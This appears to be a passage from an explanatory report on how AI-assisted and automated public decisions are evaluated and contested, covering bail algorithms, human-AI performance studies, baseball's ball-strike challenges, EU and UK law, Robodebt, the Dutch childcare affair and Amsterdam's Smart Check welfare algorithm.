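Rambachan concludes that replacing the judges who make such mistakes with an algorithm would improve on their decisions. The New York report's conclusion is more limited. Its statistical rule did better for most weights given to the harm of needless detention, but for some it did no better or did worse. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so the findings may not describe its courts today.

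### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A court can avoid some of these assumptions by randomising which cases come with AI advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges choose between cash bail and release on a signature. In about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk tool that uses age and criminal history.

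The trial could measure the effect on errors even though many outcomes were missing. Let c be the share of defendants who get cash bail, m the share who get a signature release and then fail to appear, and r the share who would fail to appear if everyone got a signature release. Cash bail then covers r − m of the people who would have failed to appear, so the share who get it needlessly is c − (r − m). Adding the missed cases gives:

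error rate = 2m + c − r

Nobody knows r, but random assignment makes it the same, apart from chance, with and without the recommendation. Subtracting one error rate from the other therefore cancels r and leaves only what the court can observe.

Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases when they could not see it and in 75.5 per cent when they could. Their error rate did not change, so a court that measured success by agreement would have reported an improvement where there was none.

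The PSA alone made more errors than the judges in predicting failure to appear and new violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail too often. A large language model also did worse than the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a different model and set its release rule to match the judges' own jailing or crime rate, so their findings do not conflict with these. An algorithm's performance depends on the cut-off as well as the prediction, so neither study shows whether algorithms in general are better than judges.

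In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of the overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm and were more likely to use relevant information that it lacked. Separate records would let a court identify these judges.

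### Proxy outcomes

An available outcome may be only a proxy for the one that matters, used because it is easier to measure. *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, gives the example of judging patients' health by what their care costs. Costs fall when people stop seeing a doctor or miss a screening test, so a programme could appear to succeed while its patients got sicker.

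Rambachan and Ludwig's estimate of how many judges made systematic mistakes depended on the outcome they measured. When they scored judges on whether defendants failed to appear, at least 20 per cent of the judges made such mistakes. When they counted either a failure to appear or a new arrest as misconduct, the figure was at least 64 per cent. It was again at least 20 per cent when they treated failure to appear, non-violent crime and violent crime as separate outcomes that a judge might weigh differently.

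The judges' decisions were the same each time. Rambachan and Ludwig describe the judges' task as predicting failure to appear, so the 64 per cent partly reflects a test of something other than that task. An arrest is also only a proxy for a crime, because it depends on where police patrol and whom they stop.

### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

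The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI system was better, adding a person reduced performance (g = −0.54). One set of experiments found both patterns with the same design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

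Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Combinations of people and AI did worse at making decisions than at creating content, such as text or images.

In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the 2024 analysis with studies of generative AI. They covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, and found the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is lower than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is not good evidence of a decline.

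Results were better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect from them. Both findings are exploratory, because studies that share one feature often share others, and those other features may explain the results.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* come with a score for the AI system alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not whether the people improved on the AI. Neither analysis provides much evidence about AI systems that check finished human decisions. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input.

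In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. A second agent, built on a different family of models, checked a sample and mostly agreed. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that this agreement does not establish accuracy, because different models may make similar errors. They checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage.

### Noise audits

A noise audit measures how far decision-makers differ on identical cases. An office gives the same files to several people, who judge them without conferring, and calculates the spread of their answers. It can also slip a few files back into someone's pile weeks later to see whether she judges them the same way.

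Suppose five caseworkers assess the same claim and award £400, £460, £500, £520 and £620. The average is £500, and the correct award is £480. Their average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the gap between the average award and the correct one, here £20. Noise is the standard deviation of the awards, about £73. Their squares are 400 and 5,280, so noise accounts for 93 per cent of the total squared error. Guidance that corrected the average by £20 would barely help the next claimant, because her award would still depend mainly on who handled her file.

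Auditors can measure noise without knowing the correct award, so they can do it even when outcomes are missing. Cases in New York are assigned to judges almost at random, which allows a rough version of the same test. If two judges see similar defendants and one jails far more of them, the difference probably comes from the judges.

An AI system that always gives the same answer to the same file has no noise in this sense, but it may repeat the same mistake thousands of times. A more demanding audit would run one file through several models built on different reasonable assumptions, as Steging and Zbiegień did for two defendants. If the risk score changes substantially, it depends a good deal on a developer's choice that the defendant never sees.

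### What affected families know about the data

Data can be accurate and still misleading. According to HRDAG, members of the public who read police records for the Beneath the Surface project recognised sexual assaults that someone might otherwise have classed as something less harmful, such as an improper search. An AI system trained on the official categories would have learned the milder classification.

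HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also examined the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the risk score whose errors hotline workers had sometimes caught. They found that it unfairly categorised certain families as high risk. HRDAG says the project taught both organisations the value of involving the public in correcting bias when evaluating such tools. Its account gives no error rates and does not describe how families' knowledge changed the analysis, so it supports the general case for involving the public better than it supports any estimate of the benefit.

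In a hypothetical case, a county's records show that a mother has used public mental-health services, and a model treats this as a sign of risk. She explains that she sought treatment early, and that a richer neighbour with the same condition sees a private therapist who reports nothing to the county. The record is correct, but it partly measures who relies on public services. An analyst can then remove that information from the model and see which families' scores fall.

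The outcome used to test a prediction may also need scrutiny. The Allegheny tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home, which officials and courts decide. If they remove children from poor families too readily, a model that predicts removals well will reproduce the error and still score highly. Parents whose children were removed may know about circumstances missing from the file. They also have a stake in the answer, so analysts should check their accounts against other evidence, as they would check a caseworker's.

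### Judgements that no outcome can settle

Two judges may agree that a defendant has a 15 per cent chance of missing his hearing and still disagree about whether to jail him. If they released 100 such people and 15 failed to appear, their estimate of the risk would have been right. They differ over how bad it is to jail someone who would have come back, and that disagreement can't be resolved from court records.

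Rambachan and Ludwig's test has the same difficulty. If a judge's preferences could depend on anything about a defendant, any pattern of decisions would be consistent with some set of preferences. The researchers could identify mistakes only by assuming which characteristics affect her preferences and which affect only her estimate of risk. Which preferences a judge ought to have is a question for law and ethics.

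Even a good measurement settles a dispute only if people agree to treat it as final. When a tennis ball lands a millimetre from the line, the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system may get the call wrong, because that distance is well within the average error Almog and colleagues give for it. Its reading still decides the point because the sport's rules treat it as final.

Evidence can test parts of a judgement that has no measurable right answer. When a family court decides which parent a child will live with, nobody can observe the life the child would have had in the other home. But a reviewer can check whether the father had lost his job, whether the judge treated similar families alike, and whether her reasons address what the child said. A ruling that passes these checks may still be wrong, and a parent who thinks so will have to argue that on appeal.

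## How an affected person gets a decision reviewed

Contestation is an affected person's challenge to a decision, with a claim to reasons and a fresh look at the case. The cleaner in the invented benefit office, whose award left out her childminder, goes through six steps if everything works:

| Step | What happens in her case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter tells her about the award and how to challenge it | The letter goes to an old address |
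| Reasons | The office shows her which costs it counted | She learns only the total |
| Challenge | She points out the missing childcare costs | The deadline passes while she looks for advice |
| Fresh look | A different caseworker reads the whole file | The second caseworker reads only the first one's summary |
| Remedy | The office corrects the award and pays what it owes her | It pays the right amount in future but no arrears |
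| Correction for others | The office looks for other awards that left out childcare | It closes her file and changes nothing else |

People can't ask for the reasons behind a decision they never hear about, and without the reasons they can't tell which fact to dispute. If an office told a cleaner only that her claim had a risk score of 71, she wouldn't know what to challenge, but she could spot the mistake at once if its letter wrongly listed her childcare costs as zero.

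Correcting the same error for other people is the easiest step to leave out, because the cleaner gains nothing from it and the official who reopens her file usually has no authority over theirs.

### What makes the fresh look real

A second official who has five minutes to read the same file, with the first decision on top, will probably agree with that decision. Her agreement adds little, because she has seen nothing that could have led her to a different decision.

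New information usually comes from the claimant, who may point to a letter that everyone overlooked. It matters just as much when an AI system does the reviewing, because rerunning the same model on the same data will normally produce the same score.

The reviewer also needs independence, time and the authority to replace the decision. A caseworker who reviews her own manager's refusals has a reason to uphold them. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in *Human review* that people who review AI decisions need a manageable caseload, suitable training and enough independence to influence senior managers. Organisations should also have a way to reopen cases if a reviewer proves unreliable. The guidance also suggests testing reviewers with deliberately misleading information. Such tests can help distinguish a reviewer who changes nothing because the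 first decisions were good from one who isn't reading them.

### Baseball's challenge system

Baseball players can have a machine review decisions that affect them, and statisticians count every result. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. In 2026, Major League Baseball, North America's top professional league, began letting players challenge these calls through its Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) system, which uses Hawk-Eye tracking.

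Under the rules in Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* (2026), only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge the umpire's call, without help from managers or coaches. The system checks the pitch against a zone that is as wide as home plate and extends from 27 to 53.5 per cent of the batter's measured height. If the call was wrong, the system's call replaces it.

Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. If the score is tied after nine innings, the teams play extra innings. According to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), a team that begins an extra inning with no challenges gets one.

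This rule gives players a reason to hold back unless they are fairly sure. Let p be the chance that the umpire was wrong, G the gain from overturning the call, and C the value of saving the challenge for later. A challenge is worthwhile if pG is greater than (1 − p)C, or in other words if:

p > C / (G + C)

If the gain equals the value of the challenge, the player should be more than 50 per cent sure. If the gain is three times the value of the challenge, 25 per cent is enough. Walt Weiss, Atlanta's manager, told his players that "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have".

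A saved challenge loses its value as the game runs out, so players should take more chances late in the game, and the results broadly fit this. KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* reports that 61 per cent of challenges succeeded in the first three innings and 40 per cent in the ninth. In ninth innings played by mid-June, teams with two challenges left succeeded 36.3 per cent of the time, and teams with one left 45.7 per cent. Challenges also succeeded less often with runners on every base, when a single call can be worth several runs (41.3 per cent, against 55.1 per cent with the bases empty).

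Over the full season, players made 10,557 challenges, or 4.35 a game, and 5,686 of them succeeded. The overall rate of 54 per cent had barely moved since June, but it differed a good deal between players:

| Challenger | Challenges by mid-June | Success by mid-June | Success over the full season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catcher | 2,296 | 59.4% | 59% |
| Batter | 2,064 | 47.4% | 49% |
| Pitcher | 92 | 34.8% | 40% |
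| All | 4,452 | 53.3% | 54% |

Catchers crouch directly behind the plate and have the best view of the pitch. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* adds that pitchers are at least 50 feet away and often still moving, and that batters sometimes challenge out of frustration. A pitcher therefore does better to leave the challenge to his catcher, and a claimant may likewise do better with an adviser who has seen many similar refusals.

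### Why the share overturned is not the error rate

FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* puts umpires' accuracy in 2025, the last season before challenges, at 92.83 per cent, so about 7 per cent of calls were wrong. The share of challenged calls overturned is much higher, at 54 per cent, because players challenge the calls that look wrong to them. With the same umpire accuracy, players would win about 7 per cent of challenges if they chose calls at random, and all of them if they challenged only when they were certain and right.

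Suppose umpires get a share w of calls wrong, and players challenge a share q₁ of the wrong calls and a share q₀ of the right ones. Then:

share overturned = w·q₁ / (w·q₁ + (1 − w)·q₀)

CBS Sports reports that by mid-April players had challenged 2.6 per cent of all ball and strike calls and won 54 per cent of those challenges. They had overturned about 1.4 per cent of all calls. If umpires were still wrong 7 per cent of the time, players had challenged roughly a fifth of the wrong calls (q₁) and just over 1 per cent of the right ones (q₀). These estimates are rough because the error rate comes from the previous season and may use a slightly different strike zone. Umpires may also have changed how they call pitches now that players can challenge their calls, as tennis umpires did.

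Baseball Savant (2026) adds up the runs that each player could have gained in the 2026 season by challenging wrong calls against him while his team still had a challenge. Even catchers, who have the best view and get an almost immediate answer, gained only 40 per cent of those runs on average. Tampa Bay batter Yandy Díaz came to the plate 686 times without challenging a call.

The share of challenged calls that are overturned is also a poor way to rank umpires. Players won 66.1 per cent of their challenges against Andy Fletcher and 42.2 per cent against Jansen Visconti. Fletcher may have made more mistakes, or players may have challenged him only when his mistakes were obvious.

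Public appeals have the same problem, with higher stakes. In the invented example below, a benefit office makes 10,000 decisions, half of them about people who have an adviser. For simplicity, an appeal succeeds whenever the decision was wrong and fails otherwise.

| | Claimants with an adviser | Claimants without one |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 250 | 750 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 125 | 30 |
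| Appeals against right decisions | 75 | 20 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 62.5% | 60% |
| Wrong decisions that stand | 125 | 720 |

The office got 10 per cent of its decisions wrong. The share of appeals that succeeded (62 per cent) overstates this error rate, and successful appeals as a share of all decisions (1.55 per cent) understate it. Neither figure shows that people without an adviser received three times as many wrong decisions as people with one, because they won far fewer appeals and their success rate was almost the same.

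The people most harmed by a wrong decision may be the least likely to appeal. Someone who has lost her income may be ill, in debt or about to lose her home, and she may fear that complaining will put the rest of her benefits at risk. An office that reviews only appeals will miss cases like hers, so it also has to check a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged.

Baseball's limit on failed challenges would also be unfair in a benefit office. Each team starts with two challenges, and players learn within seconds whether they were right. A claimant who loses the right to appeal after two failures may just have had poor advice, and the next wrong decision could leave her unable to pay her rent.

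### Rights to an explanation and a human reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

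The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a large gap, because an organisation can add an employee who approves whatever the system recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in the leading case on the article. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Lawyers can still argue about how strongly a bank must draw on the score, and a bank that often departs from it may fall outside the ruling.

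In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough.

The UK has since loosened its own version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose data protection provisions are now in force, according to the ICO. Organisations may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most legal grounds, where previously there was a general ban with exceptions. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The protection now depends more on people challenging decisions, which many will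 not do.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers some decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit and education. It is only a right to an explanation and does not oblige anyone to review the case.

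It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not list Article 86 as an exception. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed them this summer. A company could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then.

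The EU AI Act may take longer to apply to older systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act covers a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems have to comply even without such a change, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives their deadline as August 2030.

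From 1 July 2027, California employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, under a law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), employers who rely "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate its output, using the underlying data or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

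National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and labels an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer finds in the employee's file that the absences were protected leave, so the employer can't use the label against him. This is a better check than signing a recommendation because the reviewer has to look for evidence.

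However, the law does not define "primarily", and the employee receives the required notice only when the employer tells him of the decision. By then the reviewer may have corroborated the output from files, without hearing from him. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) notes that a broader bill Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and would usually have required notice before an employer used the system.

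All these rights protect people from machines. None of them lets a person demand that software check a human decision, as a batter can.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

A faulty system may keep running even when people appeal and win. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and used simple automation without AI, compared the income benefit recipients had reported with their tax records. The tax records showed annual income, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. The scheme spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any gap between this average and the reported income as a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

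Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, although she reported everything correctly. To clear herself, she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

Many people paid. Some of those who appealed won, but each ruling settled only that person's debt. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, other recipients could not cite them. When Madeleine Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the court little to decide.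 In a second case that year, Deanna Amato's, the government finally conceded that averaging could not support a debt. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people.

Dutch parents who appealed against demands to repay childcare benefit often lost. The tax authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small faults, such as missing paperwork or a shortfall in the parent's own contribution to the fees. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not show that she had paid the last €200 of her share might owe the full €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Its judges were independent and had the time and authority to review decisions, but they applied the same harsh rule as the officials they were reviewing.

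Parents also struggled to find out what they had done wrong. Some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that a self-learning model had helped to select applications for checks and had treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials who received a high-risk case did not learn why the model had chosen it, so they could not have told the parents. The affair harmed tens of thousands of families, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

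An agency could treat each successful appeal as a sign that its method may be flawed and search for other decisions that rest on the same reasoning. In Australia, that would have led from Carney's first ruling to every debt based on averaging. It would have helped much less in the Netherlands, where too few parents were winning. The warning sign there was the number of parents who told the same story, which a court hearing one parent at a time was badly placed to notice.

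## How affected groups examine systems and what power they have

A hundred parents who compare their letters about childcare benefit can see a pattern that no single appeal would reveal. Groups also know about harms that occur without a decision anyone could appeal, such as the abandoned applications in the hypothetical benefit office.

A group can also question a system's purpose, whereas an appeal usually covers only whether an office applied its rules correctly. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, advised Amsterdam on an algorithm for finding incorrect welfare applications. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), he asked why the city didn't build one to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied.

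The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it. The study calls for vulnerable groups to take part in developing such systems.

Taking part does not guarantee influence. *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"* (Styles, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that the communities closest to a harm often recognise it first but lack the authority to make anyone act.

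### Forms of participation and Arnstein's ladder

The table lists five common forms of group participation, roughly from least to most power.

| Form | What the group does | What the institution has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Comments on a plan | Listen |
| Co-design | Helps to shape a system, or the tools for checking it | Share the design work, though it still chooses what to build |
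| Community audit | Looks for harms and demands changes | Usually nothing, unless a law or contract requires a reply |
| Standing panel | Advises on one plan after another | Present its plans, and sometimes answer the advice |
| Body that must consent | Approves or refuses | Wait for approval |

In one example of consultation, about 409 residents of Austin, Texas, attended five meetings on AI in 2025 and 2026. Styles and colleagues report that the residents' views directly informed recommendations for the city's AI policy. However, Styles runs Measure, the organisation behind the meetings, and the recommendations may not become policy.

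The idea of ranking participation by power comes from Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation. In 1969 she described a ladder with eight rungs, which from bottom to top are manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. She did not count manipulation and therapy as participation, because officials use them to win residents over or to "cure" them of their complaints. She called informing, consultation and placation tokenism, because officials could hear people out and then ignore them. Only the top three rungs gave citizens real power over a decision.

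The ladder is a useful check on an agency that presents a public meeting as shared control, but it oversimplifies in several ways. One group can be on different rungs at different stages of the same project. Amsterdam's welfare recipients, for example, got variables removed from an algorithm but could not stop the city from testing it. A group can also have strong formal powers but no staff to use them. The ladder ranks groups by power rather than knowledge, and a group on a low rung may find a harm that a board with a veto misses. It also treats citizens and officials as two opposing sides, each united, a simplification that Arnstein acknowledged.

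### How a community audit works

In a community audit, people who live with the effects of a system look for its harms themselves. A full audit has five steps:

1. The group chooses a system and the kinds of harm to look for.
2. Members collect examples from their own experience, or test the system on questions they know well.
3. They sort the harms and trace each one to a decision that caused it, such as the choice of training data.
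4. They check their findings against other evidence.
5. They demand specific changes from someone who can make them, and later test the system again.

*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 90-minute workshop at EurIPS 2025, an AI conference. Sixteen queer participants with technical or policy backgrounds in AI split into four groups. Each group examined one type of system: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot paid for by personalised advertising, a filter for sexually explicit images, or the work of people who label hateful posts to train content filters.

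The groups had 30 minutes to fill in a worksheet that sorted harms into four categories, originally designed for risks to children online.

| Category | What it covers | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What a system produces, promotes or removes | An image filter removes drag performers' pictures regardless of context |
| Conduct | What a system lets people and companies do | Advertisers exploit what a user told a chatbot about coming out |
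| Contact | Connections that a system makes or breaks | A chatbot takes the place of professional care |
| Contract | The terms on which people use a system | Users who refuse profiling may lose a chatbot's main features |

The worksheet also took participants through the stages of building a system, with questions such as who had decided that the problem needed solving. All four groups traced harms to how the problem was defined and how data was collected. For the image filter, participants thought it mattered most who had defined "sexually explicit", and by whose norms. An ordinary accuracy test would miss problems with this definition because it scores the filter against the same definition. Participants also wanted users to be able to report wrongful removals and get a timely reply.

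Participants in the audit also accepted that a chatbot might do more good than harm for a young person who can't safely see a therapist.

The findings are best read as well-informed concerns. Participants discussed types of system rather than testing actual products, so they had no particular developer to address their demands to. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the shared worksheet may have steered the groups towards similar answers, and that conference attendees do not represent queer communities in general. The researchers had no conventional audit of the same systems for comparison, so they can't show that participants found anything experts would have missed.

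An audit in Hawaii could start from answers that AI systems have actually given. Public schools there must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers use generative AI to prepare lessons. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ChatGPT answer about Captain James Cook that described his initial welcome, growing tensions and his death in Hawaii in 1779. The answer left out the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians, and his attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief. A general accuracy check could pass this answer because the problem is what it omits.

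Zhao and colleagues held four workshops with 22 public school educators on the island of Oʻahu. The educators discussed how they used AI and where it had misrepresented their culture, then designed tools for checking AI outputs. They wanted to see the sources behind an answer, to know whether it reflected Western or Native Hawaiian accounts, and to flag problematic outputs. They also wanted to trace a source's genealogy, meaning how the knowledge had been passed down, which goes beyond the citations many AI products already provide. Genealogy is central to Hawaiian cultural practice.

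The workshops produced tool designs, but Zhao and colleagues caution that the specific designs may not suit other places. Teachers are also short of time, so an audit that depends on them adds to the workload AI was supposed to reduce. This is one reason to share auditing across a community, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. If one teacher finds a misleading account of Cook, her colleagues shouldn't have to find it again themselves.

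### Smart Check and the Participation Council

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, the algorithm de Zwart advised on, in 2019. Caseworkers in the city screen welfare applications and refer suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, refer fewer people and be right more often. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

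The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender and nationality. The city chose a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects the score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate and a third would make the decision.

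Data scientists trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the habits of the staff it was meant to improve on. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model, also found that the label "investigation-worthy" depended on subjective judgement, and that more than half of the training cases carried it, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

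In late 2021 the city presented the project to its Participation Council, a standing panel of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the panel advised the city in March 2022 to stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the panel objected that treating characteristics such as age as signs of fraud was discriminatory, that the city was using a great deal of personal data to find few irregularities, and that there was too little transparency or democratic control. In its letter, the panel noted that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. This figure slightly understated what Smart Check might find, because the system also looked for honest mistakes.

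The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the panel asked the city to abandon the algorithm. Developers removed age and other variables in response to the panel's advice, and the city went ahead.

### Bias in the model and among caseworkers

In May 2022 the city tested the first version on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how much a finding of bias depends on how bias is defined.

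| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

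Even perfect equality on that measure would not have made the third one equal. The two are related by a simple formula:

share of blameless applicants flagged = share of all applicants wrongly flagged ÷ share of applicants who are blameless

The figures imply that staff judged 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants "blameless", meaning that their applications did not need investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of all applicants in each group, it would still have flagged 28 per cent of blameless Dutch applicants and 37 per cent of blameless non-Dutch ones. The gap would be even harder to justify if staff had been too quick to judge non-Dutch applications suspicious. Choosing between these measures means deciding who should bear the harm from mistakes, and data scientists have no special authority on that question.

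The developers then gave some training cases more weight and others less, so that the model would associate non-Western nationality less strongly with errors. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost equal shares of wrongful flags. But a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, widened. De Zwart warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

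The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased too, but against different groups. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

Nearly 1,600 applications went through Smart Check in a live pilot that ran in 2023 and ended that summer. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in the month the city had set for its launch, a year after the Participation Council advised against it.

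The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that a flagged application needed investigating barely changed. It suspects that the threshold for flagging was too low, because suspicious cases were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the cause of the new bias is less clear.

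The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It says the bias analysis was inconclusive and the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports gives more detail and has published its data, so its version is easier to check, although the underlying figures come from the city. Sources also disagree about whether a caseworker screened the same applications during the pilot. If the model had replaced that screening, as Lighthouse Reports understood, nobody could directly compare the model with caseworkers.

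In November 2023 de Zwart recommended ending the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Project staff had wanted another year to improve the model. The elected council backed the alderman in April 2024. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

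The city went back to screening by caseworkers, whose bias it had just measured. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told reporters that the council had always considered the old process discriminatory. The city promised a report on human bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025. It could run its bias test on caseworkers' flags every year, even if it never uses an algorithm again.

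The Participation Council did not last much longer than Smart Check. In January 2024 the elected council abolished it because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, according to the official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), which does not mention Smart Check. Clients and their representatives hold at least six of up to twelve seats on a successor panel, under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025). Another set of rules, from Gemeente Amsterdam (2025), bars former members of the old panel, so those who examined Smart Check can't join the new one.

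### Oakland and authority outside the institution

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that participation can't hold an institution to account unless some authority outside it exists before anyone is consulted. They blame the "legibility trap", in which agencies record participation in categories fixed in advance, such as attendance figures and coded feedback. A request for better data security fits these categories, but a demand not to build the system does not.

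They base this on 22 documents about three American cases, including Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. In Detroit, the police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Residents campaigned against it at public hearings, but the council voted in 2020 to extend the contract. A 2021 ordinance requires a hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology, but it exempts emergencies and lets the police define them.

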